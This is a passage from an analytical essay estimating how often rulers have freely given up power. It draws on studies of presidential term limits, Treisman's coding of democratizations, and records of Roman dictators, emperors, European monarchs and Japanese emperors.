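The evidence supports the claim that courts stopped few attempts. It is harder to say whether protest or party defection mattered more, because each encouraged the other. The count also leaves out deterrence, since a president who knows that the judges or his party will refuse may never make the attempt.

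*Time to go* (Cassani and Tomini 2023) distinguishes two ways an African term limit can hold: compliance and enforcement. Data on exits don't show this distinction clearly. Muluzi spent more than a year trying to avoid his term limit before announcing in 2003 that he would not seek a third term, but a coder who saw only his departure would record a regular exit at a term limit.

### The value of office and the price of leaving

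Baturo studied why some presidents defy their term limits and found that both means and motive matter, according to *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, 2021). A president who founded or controls his party, and who dominates the legislature and the courts, can get round the limit fairly easily. The more money he can extract from the office, the harder he finds it to leave.

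Whether leaders step down also depends on how dangerous it is for them to leave office. Versteeg and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alexandre Debs, which found that leaders are more willing to step down when they can count on decent treatment afterwards. This fits the high rates of exile and prison among leaders who lost power irregularly. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues similarly that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after a break. If so, obeying such a limit is weaker evidence of restraint, because the president is giving up less.

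Presidents who remove their term limits seem to stay in office longer. Maboudi and colleagues matched 3,409 leaders between 1875 and 2015 with the constitutional changes made under them, and found that removing a term limit was associated with a more than 40 per cent lower risk of losing office. If the risk is the same every year, expected time in office is one divided by that risk, so a 40 per cent reduction multiplies the expected time by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

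The true effect is probably smaller. The study treats each leader as a single observation, with explanatory variables that stay fixed over time. But a president usually has to survive several years before he can remove a limit, and one who loses office after six months never gets the chance. Leaders who removed their limits had therefore usually lasted several years already. The same problem affects the raw averages for time in office, which are about ten years for leaders who removed a limit and about two for leaders who changed the constitution in other ways. A fairer comparison would take presidents who had all lasted, say, eight years, and follow them from the day some of them abolished the limit.

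Leaders who extend their terms are not necessarily safe in office. Zhu cites Baturo's finding that 62 per cent of leaders who did so in non-democratic countries since 1945 were eventually overthrown or assassinated in office.

### Elected leaders who weakened democracy

Viktor Orbán lost the Hungarian election of April 2026 after sixteen years in power. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) includes his defeat among 27 episodes since 1999, in 22 countries, in which an elected leader eroded democracy. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six lost an election and six left because of term limits. The leaders spent nine years in office on average.

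Six in 27 is 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 41. Some of the 27, including Orbán, had no term limit to obey, so this is not a rate of compliance. Some of the six also gave up little by leaving. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico accepted his limit partly because his hand-picked successor, from his own party, was going to take over. In Ecuador, leaders of Rafael Correa's party feared that he would lose if he ran again and encouraged him to step aside. His successor then began to restore democracy, which Correa's supporters had not expected. Presidents who hand over to an ally can therefore lose very different amounts of power.

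Corrales and Stokes consider protest less effective than Versteeg and colleagues do. They find that demonstrations seldom drove such leaders from office directly (Ukraine in 2014 is an exception) and often gave them an excuse for repression, as in Turkey after 2013. But the two studies cover different questions. Protesters can block an amendment by frightening just a few legislators, or the president, before a known deadline, while removing a president mid-term usually takes much more.

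Referendums on term limits have had mixed results. Hugo Chávez lost one on abolishing Venezuela's limits in 2007 and won another in 2009, after extending the proposal to every elected post. Evo Morales lost one in Bolivia in 2016, ran again anyway, and lost power in the crisis that followed.

Corrales and Stokes count only Venezuela and Nicaragua as cases where a leader went on to build a consolidated authoritarian system. These two cases are the closest to unchecked power, and neither is an example of restraint. Nicolás Maduro inherited the Venezuelan system from Chávez and held power until the United States removed him.

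Other leaders have recently loosened their limits. In May 2025, Faure Gnassingbé of Togo moved from the presidency to a new, more powerful post with no term limit. That July, El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, allowed indefinite re-election. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) recounts that the Trump Organization sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term. Remarks and merchandise alone would not count as an attempt under Versteeg and colleagues' rules.

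### Presidents who could have stayed

Versteeg and colleagues recorded no attempt to evade the limit in 174 of the 234 cases in which a president reached the end of the permitted time in office. Some of those presidents may have been strong enough to stay. Others were like Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who later admitted that he had wanted to stay but said he never tried because he knew he would fail. He obeyed the limit, but he did not give up power he could have kept. Norms such as the two-term custom that George Washington began also matter, and Versteeg and colleagues do not claim to know how many presidents left because of the constitution itself.

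Most of the presidents who obeyed probably faced working checks. *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024) reports that African countries that uphold term limits have a median score of 65 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties, compared with 21 for countries where leaders have evaded them. Causation runs both ways, since a president who evades his limit often weakens courts and opponents too. But in the freer countries, a president who wanted to stay would have had to overcome a real opposition, so his departure reveals little about what he would have done without one.

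Data on whether leaders obey term limits may leave out the most secure rulers, because some of them have no limit. Maboudi and colleagues describe research by Kristin McKie on why some African countries adopted term limits and others didn't. A party that controlled the drafting of the constitution and expected to keep winning often left term limits out. Incumbents who were less sure of winning the next election accepted limits as insurance against a rival who might otherwise stay in power indefinitely. A term limit is therefore partly a sign that the ruler already had competition. King Mswati III of Eswatini, whom the Africa Center lists with 37 years in power, has no term limit.

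The sixteen presidents who abolished their limits were strong enough to stay, but they cannot provide a base rate either, because they were selected for having stayed. The denominator must also include equally strong presidents who left without trying to stay, who are among the 174. To find them, a researcher could check which presidents had enough votes in parliament to pass an amendment when their final terms were ending, and whether the courts and the army would have accepted it.

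## How often democratization was the rulers' choice

Data on transitions to democracy include some rulers whom the data on term limits leave out, such as kings and ruling parties with no term limit. But a country can become a democracy because its rulers wanted it to, because they couldn't prevent it, or because they miscalculated. The date of the first free election doesn't show which, so a researcher needs evidence of what the rulers intended.

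In *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined accounts of democratizations since 1800. He concludes that deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them, and that in more than two thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through their own mistakes.

### Coding 270 transitions

Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require a large move toward democracy, such as a rise of six points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale of political regimes. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote. The rest combine the two. The eight definitions together produced 316 episodes, but Treisman dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform behind the change in the data. Pakistan's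 Polity score, for example, rose in the late 1940s apparently because the country's new leaders had less charisma than its founder. That left 270 episodes, and each definition covers between 51 and 183 of them.

Treisman wrote a synopsis of each episode, using more than 2,000 sources in all, including histories, newspapers, diplomatic cables and diaries. He compared the evidence with five theories of why rulers might choose democracy and with a list of ten kinds of mistake. He rated whether each theory or mistake applied on a five-point scale and counted it only if he rated it "probably" or "very probably" yes. He gave less weight to sources whose claims matched their likely bias.

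Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if another feasible choice had better prospects. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler who takes a course with a 10 per cent chance of saving his regime when another has a 20 per cent chance. A sensible gamble that fails does not count as a mistake, and neither does giving up power to avoid bloodshed, if avoiding bloodshed is what the ruler cares about most.

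Treisman classified an episode as democratization by mistake if a mistake probably contributed, even if the ruler later chose reform. He classified it as unavoidable if there was no clear mistake and the ruler fell before anyone announced reforms. He classified all other episodes as deliberate.

| Path to democracy | Average share | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 23% | 14–31% |
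| Unintended but unavoidable | 3% | 1–6% |
| By mistake | 74% | 67–85% |

The "third" in Treisman's conclusion is the share of episodes that fit at least one of the five theories, not the 23 per cent. That share averages 29 per cent and ranges from 22 to 39 per cent depending on the definition. But many of the rulers in these episodes considered a bargain only after a mistake had weakened them. Only 6 to 15 per cent of all episodes fit a theory and involve no mistake.

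### How reliable the coding is

To test his coding, Treisman had a research assistant code 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing his results. According to the online appendix to *Democracy by mistake* (2020), the two agreed on whether a mistake led to democracy in 12 of the 14, or 86 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of agreement runs from about 60 to 96 per cent. The assistant used the sources that Treisman had collected, so the test could not show whether other sources would have changed the conclusions.

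The test is least informative about deliberate choice, because Treisman put only one of the 14 episodes in that category and the assistant put two. They also disagreed about particular mistakes, with Treisman finding a major domestic policy failure in 14 per cent of the episodes and the assistant finding one in 50 per cent. Treisman takes this gap as a sign that his coding was cautious, which may be right, but it also suggests that a reader who looks for blunders can find many.

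Treisman found two or more mistakes by rulers in half of all episodes. Even if a sceptic rejected one mistake in every episode, the share of democratizations by mistake would fall from 74 per cent to about 50, still much larger than the share Treisman classified as deliberate.

A bigger problem for a base rate is that the study includes only episodes that ended in democratization. Its figure of 23 per cent is the share of democratizations that rulers chose, whereas a base rate would be the share of all autocrats who chose to democratize. If a century had 100 autocrats, 20 of their countries became democracies, and five of those transitions were deliberate, Treisman's method would give 25 per cent, but the base rate would be 5 per cent.

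Including only successful transitions also makes it hard to tell how dangerous the mistakes were. The data omit autocrats who fired on protesters and stayed in power, and a historian who knows that a ruler fell may be quicker to call his last decisions foolish. Treisman makes no general causal claim, and he acknowledges that studying only successes can't reveal much about why leaders make mistakes.

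### Ten ways to lose power by mistake

The shares below add up to far more than 74 per cent because so many rulers made more than one mistake.

| Mistake | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% | In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide protests |
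| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast |
| Domestic policy failure | 18% | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti let television show his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Foreign policy failure | 17% | Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, sure that Britain would not fight |
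| Splitting civilian supporters | 15% | Juan Perón of Argentina picked a fight with the Catholic bishops in 1955 |
| Refusing a timely concession | 13% | Louis-Philippe of France rejected a small extension of the vote in 1848 |
| Failing to watch or repress opponents | 12% | Leaders went on holiday while unrest spread, or missed a plot |
| Conceding too much | 10% | Ibrahim Abboud of Sudan allowed campus debates in 1964 and was out of power within weeks |
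| Trusting a secret democrat or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | Francisco Franco of Spain chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor |

In 1848, King Louis-Philippe of France lost his throne after refusing even a small extension of the vote. As protests spread through Paris, his minister Adolphe Thiers begged him to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters, which would have raised the electorate from about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of the population, according to Treisman's essay in Asterisk. The king said that he could not part with his majority. He soon fled to England in disguise, and a provisional government called an election with close to universal male suffrage. A list of democratizations includes France in 1848, even though its ruler had opposed the change.

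The Falklands defeat is evidence that Reynaldo Bignone, whom the American Foreign Policy Council listed as a voluntary retiree, had little power to refuse elections. He took over after the defeat had set off violent protests, divided the armed forces and forced Galtieri to resign. According to Treisman, Bignone saw no option but to return the army to its barracks.

Spain is harder to classify. Franco believed he had secured the dictatorship's future, but Juan Carlos and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, dismantled it after Franco died. Treisman counts this as democratization by mistake because Franco had misjudged his heirs. But Juan Carlos held power by then, and he chose reform. The 74 per cent may therefore include some rulers who did give up power, though probably not many, since mistakes of this type contributed to only 8 per cent of episodes and some of the successors were merely weak.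 Juan Carlos also acted partly to preserve the monarchy, which he thought could not survive without modern political institutions.

### Why deliberate choices were seldom free

None of Treisman's five theories describes a secure ruler who gives up power he could easily have kept. The theory that fits most often, in 16 per cent of episodes, is that rival groups compromised on democracy after fighting for years without a winner, as in Colombia's agreements of 1956 to 1958. A ruler in a deadlock does not have unchecked power, because his rivals have already shown that they can resist him.

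Three other theories each fit about 5 per cent of episodes. In two of them, rulers give up some power because they fear losing more. In the first, they extend political rights to head off a revolution. Treisman considers South Africa in 1994 a very probable case, since the Afrikaner elite may well have feared a revolution. In the second, rulers need people to fight for them. During El Salvador's civil war in the 1980s, officers worried that the army could not defeat the insurgents without popular support, and the junta made limited reforms to win that support.

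The third is partisan advantage. William Gladstone's government gave the vote to rural householders in Britain in the 1880s, and his colleague Joseph Chamberlain believed that the new voters would give their Liberal Party a majority. A government that extends the vote for this reason does so without being forced, but it expects to gain power.

The last theory, that rulers extend the vote to reduce patronage and corruption, fits only about 2 per cent of episodes. The clearest case is the Ottoman constitution of 1876. The reformer Midhat Pasha wanted a national assembly to control the sultan's spending, and a new sultan agreed to one. The following year the sultan banished Midhat, dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution.

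About two thirds of the deliberate democratizations, or roughly 15 per cent of all episodes, fit none of these theories. Rulers who gave up power without being forced to are most likely to be in this group, but it also includes rulers who acted under foreign occupation or international pressure. Treisman doesn't report how many faced neither.

A researcher could find out using his coding instructions, which have separate questions on whether there was mass protest, whether the country was at war or under threat of it, and whether the ruler was overthrown or resigned under strong pressure. The researcher could start with the episodes for which all three answers are no, then check those for pressure from abroad. At most a quarter of episodes could qualify, because historical accounts mention popular mobilization in 75 to 84 per cent of them.

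### Denmark in 1848

Treisman names King Frederik VII of Denmark as a ruler who "quite consciously" chose reform. Denmark had been an absolute monarchy since 1660, and its revolution was almost bloodless in the capital. The episode meets only two of the eight definitions, both based on the Polity scale, although these facts make it look like a good candidate for a ruler freely giving up power.

The reform began before the pressure reached its height. Frederik's father had begun revising the country's advisory assemblies in 1847, and Frederik came to the throne on 20 January 1848. According to Aarhus University's *Revolution, constitutional struggles and mass politics*, the government announced plans for a new constitution on 28 January. News of the revolution in Paris did not reach Copenhagen until a month later. The same history describes Frederik as having no desire to be an absolute monarch,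 and contemporaries generally thought he lacked the skills for it.

But the January plan would not have ended absolute rule. It offered a joint assembly with greater powers and a modest extension of the vote. At first Frederik seemed willing to keep the old system and reject the liberals' demands. He gave up absolute power only in March, after revolutions in Vienna and Berlin and mass meetings in Copenhagen.

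According to *A Battle for Democracy* (Nørgaard 2018), on 20 March the opposition planned a march on the royal palace. By then people close to Frederik had convinced him that a constitution was unavoidable, and on the morning of the 21st he told his cabinet that he agreed with the opposition. Between 12,000 and 15,000 people marched that day and learned on the way that he had already given in.

Aarhus University puts the turning point a day later, when a letter from Kiel convinced the king that the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein were in open rebellion and he sent for the liberal leaders. Frederik acted under a threat in both accounts, and the two are consistent if he accepted a constitution on the 21st and liberal ministers on the 22nd.

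Frederik also kept much of his power. Under the 1849 constitution he appointed and dismissed ministers, and no law could pass without his signature. The share of the population that could vote rose from about 3 to 15 per cent.

Frederik therefore seems to have given up power in Denmark early and fairly willingly, but under pressure. He might have held out for a while, since supporters of the old system remained relatively strong, and his lack of interest in ruling alone probably made the change more peaceful. Louis-Philippe faced a similar choice a month earlier and refused. But the only evidence of what Frederik would have done without a crowd on its way to the palace is his offer in January, which was much more limited.

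### Greece in 1974

Greece is the worked example in the appendix and is also in Thorsen's dataset. A group of officers seized power there in 1967. Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis later ousted the regime's leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, whom he suspected of planning to liberalise, and ran the regime himself. Treisman therefore treats Ioannidis as the incumbent in 1974.

In July 1974 Ioannidis backed a coup in Cyprus, apparently hoping that union with Greece would make his regime popular. Turkey invaded the island on 20 July. The next day, one of his aides told the heads of the armed forces that Greece would attack Turkey on all fronts. The commanders refused because they knew their forces were unprepared. They forced Ioannidis out and recalled Konstantinos Karamanlis, a civilian politician, to be prime minister.

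Treisman concluded that two mistakes, provoking Turkey and alienating the commanders, very probably contributed to democratization. He was less sure about a third, the crushing of a student protest in November 1973. Troops killed at least 34 people, but the immediate result was a more hardline leader, Ioannidis, rather than democracy. He judged all five theories of deliberate choice unlikely to apply.

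Thorsen, by contrast, counted Phaedon Gizikis, the general who held the title of president, as a dictator who left voluntarily. Treisman mentions Gizikis only in passing in his coding of the case, noting that the chiefs of staff told him on 20 July that they could not fight the Turkish forces.

Thorsen asked how freely one man had left office, while Treisman asked whether the people who controlled the regime had meant to give up power. Thorsen also relied on obituaries of Gizikis, which were bound to give prominence to the handover to civilians. Treisman used histories of the junta and a US embassy cable that recorded Ioannidis's doubts about his decision. Both could be right, since Gizikis may have willingly given up his post when someone else had held the real power.

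Ioannidis held unchecked power until 21 July, when the other officers forced him out. Gizikis and the commanders then arguably held power briefly, but it was far from unchecked, because their army was unfit to fight and they faced a Turkish invasion. They handed power to civilians when they might have installed another general. Neither man is a good example of restraint, although a careful dataset lists one of them as a voluntary departure.

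### Ruling parties that expected to win

Some political scientists think rulers choose democracy more often than Treisman allows. In *The Strength to Concede*, Dan Slater and Joseph Wong (2013) argue that a strong ruling party may accept free elections because it expects to do well in them. Their main cases are Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Riedl and co-authors (2020) extend the argument beyond Asia in *Authoritarian-Led Democratization*.

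Treisman agrees that a ruler who democratizes for this reason has not made a mistake, but he disagrees about how often it happened and reads the same Asian cases differently. He thinks South Korea in 1987 and 1988 probably fits the theory that rulers extend rights to prevent a revolution, but he counts Taiwan and Indonesia among the regimes that trusted the wrong person. Veterans of Taiwan's ruling party were so angry with the reformist president Lee Teng-hui that they expelled him after his term ended. In Indonesia, B. J. Habibie, whom the dictator Suharto had picked as his successor, introduced reforms that undermined the ruling party's bosses and the generals.

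Lee Teng-hui's expulsion shows that part of his party regretted the outcome. It is weaker evidence about what the party's leaders expected when they agreed to compete, since people who lose a reasonable bet are often angry too. A win can likewise be weak evidence that a ruler judged his chances well. Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, was writing his victory speech on election night in 1990, shortly before he lost. Treisman lists that defeat as an electoral mistake, but if Ortega had won, the same election might have looked like a confident concession from a position of strength.

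On either view, few rulers meant to lose power, so the dispute matters less to the question of restraint than it seems. A party that sees a one-in-five chance of defeat gives something up when it allows a fair election, but much less than a ruler who resigns. If the party loses and could still annul the result, accepting defeat takes more restraint than allowing the election did.

### Constitutions that protect departing rulers

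A ruler who doubts that he can win elections may still agree to leave if he can ensure his own safety. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo found that among dictators who left office between 1875 and 2004, those who had created a constitution that stayed in force under democracy were less likely to be severely punished.

Dictators who can impose a constitution on their successors are probably stronger to begin with, and their strength might be what keeps them safe. Albertus and Menaldo tried to allow for this with instrumental variables. This statistical method uses only those differences in who had such a constitution that are thought to be unrelated to the dictator's other advantages. The result held, though the method works only if those differences are in fact unrelated.

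They also identify several sources of this protection: the armed forces' continuing political influence after the transition, the old elite's continuing control of local politics, proportional representation (which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote), and the election of right-wing governments. A general with allies in the army and local government depends less on promises of safety from politicians who may soon lose office. Augusto Pinochet, for example, spent the years after his referendum defeat negotiating protections for the Chilean military. Kenan Evren, who led Turkey's 1980 coup, later regretted that he had not created a party to defend the army's interests.

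Such protection probably persuades some dictators to leave when they would otherwise fight to stay. But a dictator who keeps allies in the army and local government keeps some of his power, so the dictators who leave most safely have often given up only part of theirs.

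## Roman dictators and European monarchs

A count of modern dictators depends on whom the researcher considers a dictator. Older offices reduce this problem because lists survive of nearly everyone who held them. How often the people listed gave up power depended heavily on what their office required. Roman dictators almost always gave it up, while European kings seldom did.

### The Roman dictatorship before 202 BC

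A dictator in the Roman Republic was an emergency official. Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led the state. In a crisis the Senate would advise them to name a dictator, and one of them could choose any man except himself. The dictator received a specific task and was supposed to resign when he had finished it, or after six months at most. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts roughly 70 men who served about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC. None of them seized control of the state or led a major violent insurrection.

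A 2022 review of Mark Wilson's book *Dictator* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review reports that only one Roman dictator tried to stay beyond the limits of his mandate. The review gives a total of 66 dictatorships, which is close to the number of men who held the office, while the publisher's page for Wilson's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship* gives at least 85. One attempt is 1.5 per cent of 66 and 1.2 per cent of 85, so the choice of total hardly matters here.

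The one offender was probably Lucius Manlius, whom a consul named dictator in 363 BC to perform a religious rite, hammering a nail into a temple wall. Manlius wanted to command a war against the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and began enlisting men so harshly that he caused an outcry. The Roman historian Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita* that all the tribunes of the plebs, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, resisted Manlius, and that he then resigned, "either voluntarily or through compulsion". Livy evidently couldn't tell whether Manlius was forced out, which is the third test of relinquishment.

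The number of overstayers also depends on which limit applied. Several dictators served for more than six months and would count as overstayers if that limit were applied strictly. Wilson suspects that the six-month limit fell into disuse because the first dictators set the example of resigning once the task was done. If dictators only had to resign when they finished their task, Manlius was the only one who overstayed.

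### How reliable the list is

The standard list of Roman dictators has 84 entries up to 202 BC, and 60 of them date from before 290. According to *The Early Roman Dictatorship*, a conference paper, the Samnite Wars (343–290 BC) took place nearly a century before the Romans began to write narrative history. The fifth-century entries are even older, and ancient writers disagreed about who the first dictator was.

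The official lists include four years that look invented, in which a dictator governed and Rome elected no consuls. If those years were real, four dictators held power for about twice the usual maximum. But they appear in no other ancient source, and the historian Tim Cornell, quoted in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, calls them "a blatant antiquarian fabrication".

Other errors probably make the dictators look better. Later Romans admired early dictators such as Cincinnatus for going home promptly. Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius both thought the first dictators' good behaviour, rather than any rule, had set the limits of the office. Writers who believed this had a reason to make each resignation sound voluntary.

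The 24 entries from 287 BC onwards are closer to the time of the first Roman historians, although several of them are doubtful too. None of these dictators is known to have tried to stay in office past his term. But even if each had a 12 per cent chance of trying, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 24 did.

### Why dictators went home

Many dictators had very little power to give up. Consuls appointed about a quarter of all dictators (21 of 84) to hold elections, usually so that neither consul had to hurry back from a war. The last seven, from 213 to 202 BC, all had that job. Others organised a festival or drove in a nail as a religious ritual. One enrolled new senators in 216 BC, after many had died in the battle of Cannae.

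Dictators who commanded armies had more power, but Devereaux argues that they lacked the means to keep it. The other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator whose term was over. The tribunes were outside his authority and could obstruct him, and only an assembly could pass the laws he proposed. His soldiers were citizens serving in a militia, so he would have had to persuade voters to abolish their own assemblies. A six-month command was also too short to win the soldiers' personal loyalty. Wilson also thinks that dictators before the first century BC could not count on a loyal army, though his reviewer considers the point debatable.

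Resigning early also helped a dictator's career. If he solved the crisis in three weeks and stepped down, he earned a reputation for public spirit, and he had little to gain by waiting out his six months.

In Livy's account, the censor Appius Claudius refused to resign when his 18 months were up in 310 BC. In a speech against him, a tribune sarcastically asked how stupid he thought the men were who had given up a dictatorship within twenty days. But three other tribunes protected Appius, and he stayed. Manlius had faced united opposition from the tribunes. The Romans who kept to their terms may have been as ambitious as Appius but had less hope of staying in office.

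The dictators' nearly perfect record of stepping down is therefore weak evidence about unchecked power, because few if any of them pass the first test: they probably could not have stayed in office. The record is a reasonable guide to what people do with a short, narrow emergency command when everyone around them can still say no.

Rome appointed no dictators for more than a century after 202 BC. The next two men to hold the title had armies of their own. Lucius Cornelius Sulla became dictator in 82 BC while his troops were killing his opponents, and resigned in 79. Julius Caesar took the office in perpetuity in 44 BC, and assassins killed him about two months later. Devereaux treats their dictatorships as a new office with an old name. Both men could have stayed in power and one resigned, but two cases are too few to give a useful rate. Counting them with the earlier 85 dictators would obscure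 their record, because those men did not have the choice to stay.

### Roman emperors

Caesar's heir, Augustus, turned down the dictatorship in 22 BC. According to the review of Wilson's book, he had already found other ways to rule absolutely, so he gave up no power by refusing. The emperors who followed him had no fixed term and no task to complete, and they normally ruled until they died.

Most Roman emperors died violently. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer who studies risk at Georgia Tech, examined the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. He found that 43 of them (62 per cent) died violently, a count that includes suicide and death in combat as well as assassination (Georgia Tech 2020; Science 2.0). A later study, covered by IFLScience, found that only one emperor in four died of natural causes. If the two studies used similar lists, roughly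 one death in eight was neither clearly violent nor clearly natural, probably because the ancient accounts are unclear or disagree.

These studies count deaths, so they don't reveal how many emperors abdicated first. General histories offer very few cases:

- Diocletian retired in 305 and stayed retired. He had been seriously ill, and a hostile writer of the time claimed that his junior colleague Galerius had pushed him out.
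- Maximian, his co-emperor, abdicated on the same day because Diocletian insisted, and took the title back the following year.
- Licinius gave up his title in 324 after losing a civil war to Constantine, who later had him killed.

Only one of the 69 emperors, Diocletian, has a good claim to pass all three tests. That is 1.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 8 per cent. Historians disagree about which short-lived claimants were really emperors, so a different list might add a case or two.

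As with modern dictators, this very low rate partly reflects how dangerous the job was. Saleh found that the risk of death was high for a new emperor and then declined. Each new emperor paid the army a bonus, which at times gave soldiers a financial reason to want another one. An emperor whose own guards might profit from his death did not hold unchecked power. Retirement was not much safer, because a former emperor could become someone's candidate for the throne, as the fate of Licinius suggests.

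### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Kings had less reason than emperors to fear their soldiers, especially where everyone knew who would inherit. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compiled data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states to find out whether primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, protected kings from being overthrown. They define a monarch as anyone allowed by law or custom to rule for life.

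They compared it with election, usually by a small elite, and with agnatic seniority, under which the king's brothers inherit before his sons. The last column below is the share of monarchs deposed divided by the average length of reign.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic enemies | Average reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
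| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

Kokkonen and Sundell explain the differences by two problems that every autocrat faces. If he has no clear heir, the nobles have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can promise to reward them after his death. If he does have an heir, the heir gains from killing him. A son who is 22 years younger can wait to inherit, but a brother of nearly the same age may never reign unless he seizes the throne. Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by their sons.

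Kings who were already strong may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods within the same state. The risk of deposition was still 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a summary of a later book, reports a similar pattern in 27 monarchies, along with fewer civil wars when the crown passed to a new ruler.

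A safe succession should also have made retirement easier. A king with an adult son could hand over the crown without starting a war, and the new king would usually have less reason to kill him than a stranger would. The modern dictators in the American Foreign Policy Council's table lost power by force or violent death at about five times the yearly rate of kings under primogeniture.

### The missing abdications

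Kokkonen and Sundell's published figures cannot show how many monarchs abdicated. Their study is about overthrow, so it reasonably counts forced abdications, murders and deaths in civil war as depositions, and groups voluntary abdications with natural deaths.

The percentages imply about 330 depositions, so any free abdications must be among the other 630 or so reigns. Kokkonen and Sundell also report an older coding that leaves out murders and most deaths in civil war. Under that coding, the share deposed falls from about 35 per cent to about 17 per cent. The lower figure is the nearest available for monarchs forced off the throne alive, but it also includes removals by foreign enemies.

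General histories describe a few free or fairly free abdications. Charles V gave up his crowns in 1555 and 1556, and might appear several times in the data because Kokkonen and Sundell enter a monarch once for each state he ruled. Christina of Sweden abdicated in favour of her cousin in 1654, aged 27, because she wanted to become a Catholic and a Swedish monarch could not be one.

Two eighteenth-century kings are harder to classify. Philip V of Spain abdicated in favour of his son in January 1724, but the son died that August and Philip took the throne back. Victor Amadeus II of Sardinia abdicated in 1730 and tried to return the next year, but his son had him arrested. The arrest showed that Victor Amadeus had lost effective power, although he seems to have expected to keep some.

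Even a generous list of free abdications would probably leave the rate low. Twenty among 961 monarchs would be 2 per cent, and 48 would be 5 per cent. The Council's dictators retired voluntarily at a rate of about 1 per cent a year. The kings under primogeniture ruled for about 9,700 years in total, so at that rate nearly 100 of them would have abdicated. That many probably didn't. Security alone evidently didn't make kings retire, perhaps because they believed, from custom and religion, that a crown was for life.

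Manuel Eisner's study of killed kings covers a longer period than Kokkonen and Sundell's, but it counts causes of death, so it doesn't show how many monarchs gave up power. According to the University of Cambridge, where Eisner is a criminologist, he examined 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died by violence or accident, including 15 per cent who were murdered. If nobles deposed a king and he later died naturally, Eisner didn't count him among the killed, which partly explains why his figures are so much lower than Kokkonen and Sundell's 35 per cent for depositions.

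Eisner also found that the murder rate for monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. A voluntary abdication in the eleventh century would therefore be more impressive than one in the eighteenth, when a former king had less to fear. But a medieval king who entered a monastery may have done so because his enemies threatened to kill him otherwise, and a chronicle written by monks might not mention the threat.

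### Retired emperors of Japan

Nearly half of the Japanese emperors on the traditional list abdicated, including most of those who reigned between 645, when the first recorded abdication took place, and 1817. Counting abdications alone would make Japanese emperors seem far more restrained than European kings.

Emperor Shirakawa abdicated in 1087 in favour of his seven-year-old son Horikawa, but he governed from retirement until he died in 1129, through the reigns of his son, grandson and great-grandson. Historians call this system cloistered rule. Court ceremonies took up the reigning emperor's time, while a retired emperor was free to build up his own officials, estates and soldiers. Because Shirakawa kept effective power for another 42 years, his abdication fails the second test as clearly as Trujillo's departure from the presidency did.

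Shirakawa's grandson Toba doesn't count either, because he had no unchecked power to give up, although his abdication looks the same as Shirakawa's in the records. Shirakawa made him abdicate in 1123 and put Toba's small son on the throne. Toba had been emperor for 16 years, but Shirakawa had more power than he did, and Toba began to rule only when Shirakawa died.

Many other Japanese emperors had little power to give up. Regents from the Fujiwara family dominated the court for much of the tenth and eleventh centuries, often by placing children on the throne. From the late twelfth century, military rulers called shoguns held much of the real power. Akihito, who abdicated in 2019, had no powers of government under the constitution and needed a special law to step down.

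The Japanese emperors most likely to have given up real power by abdicating are those from the earlier period, when a reigning emperor could still govern. Even for that period the evidence is mixed. Emperor Heizei abdicated in 809, citing illness, but tried to take power back from his brother the following year. To calculate a rate, a historian would have to establish who made the decisions before and after each of several dozen abdications. Until someone does, we know that many Japanese emperors abdicated, but not how many of them gave up power.

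In the table, a question mark means that the figure is a rough estimate and does not come from a published count.

| Office | Denominator | Resignations or abdications | Share that passes the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictators, 501–202 BC | About 85 terms | Nearly all | Close to 0%, because few could have stayed (?) |
| Sulla and Caesar | 2 men | 1 | At most 1 of 2 |
| Roman emperors, Augustus to Theodosius | 69 | About 3 (?) | 0–1.4% (?) |
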